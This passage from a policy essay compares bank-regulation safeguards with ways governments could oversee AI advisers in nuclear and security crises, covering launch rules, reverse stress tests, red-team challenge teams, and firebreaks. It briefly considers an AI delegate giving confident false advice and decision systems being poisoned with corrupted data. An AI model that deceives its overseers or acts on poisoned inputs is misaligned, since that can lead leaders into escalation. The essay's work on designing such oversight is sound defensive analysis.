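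The United States used to be stricter. From 2018, its largest banking groups needed a ratio above 5% to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and their main bank subsidiaries needed 6% to count as well capitalized. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), which took effect on April 1, 2026, replaced both figures with the Basel formula and capped the subsidiaries' requirement at 4%. This raised the subsidiaries' leverage limit from about 17 to 1 to at least 25 to 1.

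The regulators wanted the ratio to be a backstop that rarely determines how much capital a bank needs. When it does, a bank can replace a safe asset with a riskier one that pays more and still need no extra capital. Critics of the change replied that banks would pay the freed capital out to shareholders or use it for riskier business. Regulators had loosened the limit once before. From April 2020 to March 2021, they let banking groups exclude US government bonds and deposits at the Federal Reserve from the calculation because the bond market had come under severe strain.

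*Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) recounts that US regulators set a simple leverage limit in 1981, worried that it discouraged banks from holding safe assets, and moved to risk-based rules in 1990. The paper tests whether a newer leverage limit also discouraged safe holdings by comparing the 15 banks it covered with the 18 next largest. After regulators settled the new limit's details in 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the other group. The covered banks had bought riskier securities, but the study found no similar shift in their loans.

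### Human control of nuclear weapons

A state's equivalent of a leverage ratio would be a rule that applies however reassuring an AI delegate's assessment is. The best-known candidate is human control over the launch of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Britain and France have made similar commitments.

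These pledges are still only statements of principle. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a growing consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in a nuclear launch, but it reports no agreed definitions or ways to hold states to account. The nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that would turn the principle into working safeguards.

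The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, goes further than the pledges by demanding human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command and communications system. According to the United Nations, the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favor (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

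The nuclear powers could have voted that way while still insisting on a human launch decision, because they may want AI to do much of the work that leads up to it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that it could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, a state that accepted a binding rule might give up some bargaining power.

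Progress on other military uses of AI has also been slow. The first UN meeting on the subject was an informal exchange in June 2026 (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). In November, talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Even a binding pledge to leave the launch decision to a president would be a looser limit than the leverage ratio. A supervisor can calculate a leverage ratio without using the bank's risk model, but the pledge would not give the president any information independent of the AI system. The president may then base the decision entirely on the system's output, and the Arms Control Association warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment.

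A launch rule also takes effect only after a state has made its threats and the crisis has begun, whereas a leverage ratio limits a bank while it is building up its position. If a delegate's reassurance leads a state to make too many promises or accept too little warning time, the state needs limits on those choices. For example, a state that has promised to defend three allies could require itself to keep enough forces for two wars, however unlikely the delegate considers a second attack. It could also forbid commanders to raise the nuclear alert level on an AI warning unless a separate kind of sensor confirms it.

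The drawbacks of such rules are visible in every year without a crisis, and leaders would face pressure to relax them, as bank regulators did. Leaders might also take more risk in areas the rules don't cover, such as cyberattacks. States have used treaties to limit their forces, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that arms control agreements built over decades have collapsed. A state can still adopt a reserve requirement without waiting for its rivals to agree.

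### Measuring how bad a failure could be

Regulators also tried to fix VaR's failure to show how large a loss could be. Under trading rules that the Basel Committee published in 2016 and revised in 2019, banks that use their own models must calculate expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

Consider again a contract that earns 0.5 with a probability of 99.5% and loses 50 with a probability of 0.5%. Its 99% VaR is zero. The worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of the 0.5% chance of losing 50 and a 2% chance of earning 0.5, so

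expected shortfall = (0.5% × 50 − 2% × 0.5) / 2.5% = 9.6.

Under a normal distribution, the two measures hardly differ: 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 times volatility, and 99% VaR is 2.33 times. The change from VaR to expected shortfall therefore matters most for positions with rare, very large losses.

But expected shortfall still depends on the estimated probability of those losses. If the estimated chance of losing 50 is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the expected shortfall of one contract drops from 9.6 to about 0.5. To reduce this problem, the Basel rules require banks to use data from a period of severe stress, not just recent years, but a position can still look safe if its danger didn't show up in that period.

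It's too early to judge how well the new rules work, because many large banks don't yet follow them. Canada and Japan had adopted them by 2024, but in 2025 the European Union postponed its version until 2027. In the United States, the package that includes them was still a proposal in the spring of 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*.

A government could apply the idea by requiring a delegate to report both how likely its main prediction is to fail and how bad the outcome would be if it did. Suppose the delegate thinks a rival has a 98% chance of giving way to a tariff and the same chance of giving way to a naval blockade. Being wrong about the tariff would lose the state some trade, but being wrong about the blockade might lead to war. A leader who saw only the two 98% figures would miss this difference.

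States may find this easier than banks do. They have little data on how often a blockade leads to war, but they know a good deal about how much damage a war would do. Multiplying likelihood by severity would hide this difference, since the result would depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Leaders should probably see the two separately.

### Exercises in which the delegate is wrong

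In a stress test, a bank assumes that a disaster happens and estimates its losses, so it doesn't need to know how likely the disaster is. In 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups against a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The results helped restore confidence, partly because investors could compare the banks under the same assumptions and partly because the government had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it itself.

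Other tests left out the main danger. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 but needed a rescue that October. The test did not include a default by any European government, although investors were worried about one.

The large US banks got through the pandemic recession of 2020 well, but huge public support for households and companies makes it hard to know how much the stress tests helped. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising interest rates cut the value of its long-term bonds and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The bank wasn't due to take its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because the main scenario in 2022 combined a severe recession with very low interest rates.

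Some banks run reverse stress tests to find dangers that a standard scenario leaves out. They assume that the bank has failed and work backward to what could have caused the failure. A government could similarly assume that its AI delegate's advice has led to war and ask which mistake would have been enough to cause it.

It could also run exercises in which the delegate gives confident but false advice and the other players aren't told. Organizers could measure how long the staff take to notice, and whether the state has enough forces and time left to recover if they miss the error. Some exercises should include deliberate deception. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports experts' warnings that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision systems and lead to a hasty launch.

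Military history suggests two practical problems. In Millennium Challenge, a US war game held in 2002, the officer playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet with small boats and missiles. The organizers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had reason to continue because the exercise was also meant to test other things, but the episode resembles UBS's rejection of harsh scenarios as unrealistic. Exercises can also be dangerous. In November 1979, data from a training scenario reached live US warning screens and looked like a Soviet attack. A government that feeds false information to a delegate would need to keep the exercise completely separate from its real command systems.

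### Who can challenge the model

Tests do little good if nobody has the power to act on a bad result. In 2011, US regulators asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge" in guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026 with SR 26-2, which keeps effective challenge. A challenger needs enough expertise to find mistakes, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed.

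JPMorgan's experience in 2012 shows why reviewers need influence. The guidance had been in place for about nine months when the bank's investment office adopted a faulty VaR model, which reviewers had approved despite finding serious weaknesses. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with powerful risk officers tended to have less tail risk in the 2008 crisis.

The new guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices that result. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, but several of its recommendations would suit an AI delegate. It recommends that banks normally validate a model before first using it and reconsider its limits when they extend it to a new purpose. If an emergency requires them to use a model before validation is complete, they should tell users about its weaknesses and consider restricting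 its use. A government might apply these recommendations to a delegate that has advised on trade disputes and must now advise on a naval standoff.

Secrecy would make independent challenge harder for a state. A bank can show its model to a regulator and hire outside experts, while a government would worry that anyone who learned a delegate's weaknesses might pass them to a rival. The government could give a small team with security clearance full access to the delegate and its records, and have the team report to the legislature as well as to the leader. If a private company built the delegate, the government would need the right to test it thoroughly. Banks have a milder version of this problem because vendors often keep their code and data private. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to understand and monitor the models they buy.

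Israeli military intelligence offers a precedent for challenge inside a secret organization. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, it set up a unit to argue against its own prevailing assessments. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel on October 7, 2023, so a government can institutionalize dissent for half a century and still be misled by a confident assessment. That one failure doesn't prove the unit useless, because the public can't know how many errors it prevented.

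### Pauses and outside support

Stock exchanges use trading halts to give people time to think. In the United States, a 7% fall in the main share index stops trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Each time, investors had a chance to check news and arrange funding, and the market reopened the same day. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the limit was reached, and regulators dropped the system after four trading days.

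The closest thing rival states have to these financial safeguards is a hotline. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But a hotline works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

States could also agree to delays, such as a minimum time between an AI warning and any change in nuclear alert level. But neither state could be sure that the other was keeping to the delay. A delay would be easier to agree on in peacetime, and easier to keep to if both sides had weapons that could survive an attack.

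The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks are closer to a trading halt because each state could build them into its own systems and wouldn't need a rival's cooperation during a crisis. They could restrain an automated response, but not a leader who had already accepted the delegate's advice.

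Central clearing has an even weaker counterpart in state rivalry. A clearinghouse stands between the two sides of a trade, collects collateral from both and sees the positions they hold through it. After 2008, governments required banks to use clearinghouses for many standard derivatives. Such a requirement would have addressed part of the problem with Long-Term Capital Management, whose lenders each saw only their own dealings with the fund. International inspectors can count some weapons and observe some exercises, but they can't see a government's secret commitments or make it post collateral against a threat.

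State rivalry has no equivalent of a central bank. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds faced large margin calls when bond prices fell, and their forced sales pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the cycle by buying about £19 billion of bonds. It could do this because it creates the currency and had no need to sell. A powerful ally that intervenes for one of two nuclear rivals may frighten the other instead of calming the crisis.

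### Can safeguards create false confidence?

The main objection to all these measures is that they may encourage people to take more risk by making them feel protected. Banks that passed a stress test could borrow more cheaply, and investors who expect a central bank to step in have less reason to be careful. Similarly, a government that has promised to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch may feel free to automate warning, planning and advice.

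The leverage ratio offers some of the best evidence on whether safeguards make things worse. Choi and colleagues found that the US banks it covered bought riskier securities, but they found no clear rise in those banks' overall risk of failure, apparently because the banks under most pressure from the limit also increased their capital. They found no clear fall either. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang are more optimistic in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*. Their theoretical model also predicts that banks will take more risk, but that the extra capital should more than make up for it. The objection is therefore partly right, but it doesn't show that safeguards usually make things worse.

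Some safeguards depend less than others on people judging them correctly. A spare military force or an extra hour of warning time is useful even if a leader overestimates it, provided the leader doesn't use it up on new commitments. Passing an exercise gives no such protection if the next crisis differs from the exercise. Governments should therefore rely more on reserves and delays than on good test results.

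States should also be careful about what a good result in an exercise allows. Since 2020, the Federal Reserve's stress test has helped set each large US bank's capital requirement, so a bank that does well can hold less capital, down to a fixed minimum. This makes the test another risk estimate that affects how much a bank can borrow. A state could avoid this by letting exercises tighten the limits on a delegate's use but never relax them. But the limits would then become stricter over time, even if the delegate had improved, and leaders might ignore them or look for ways around them.
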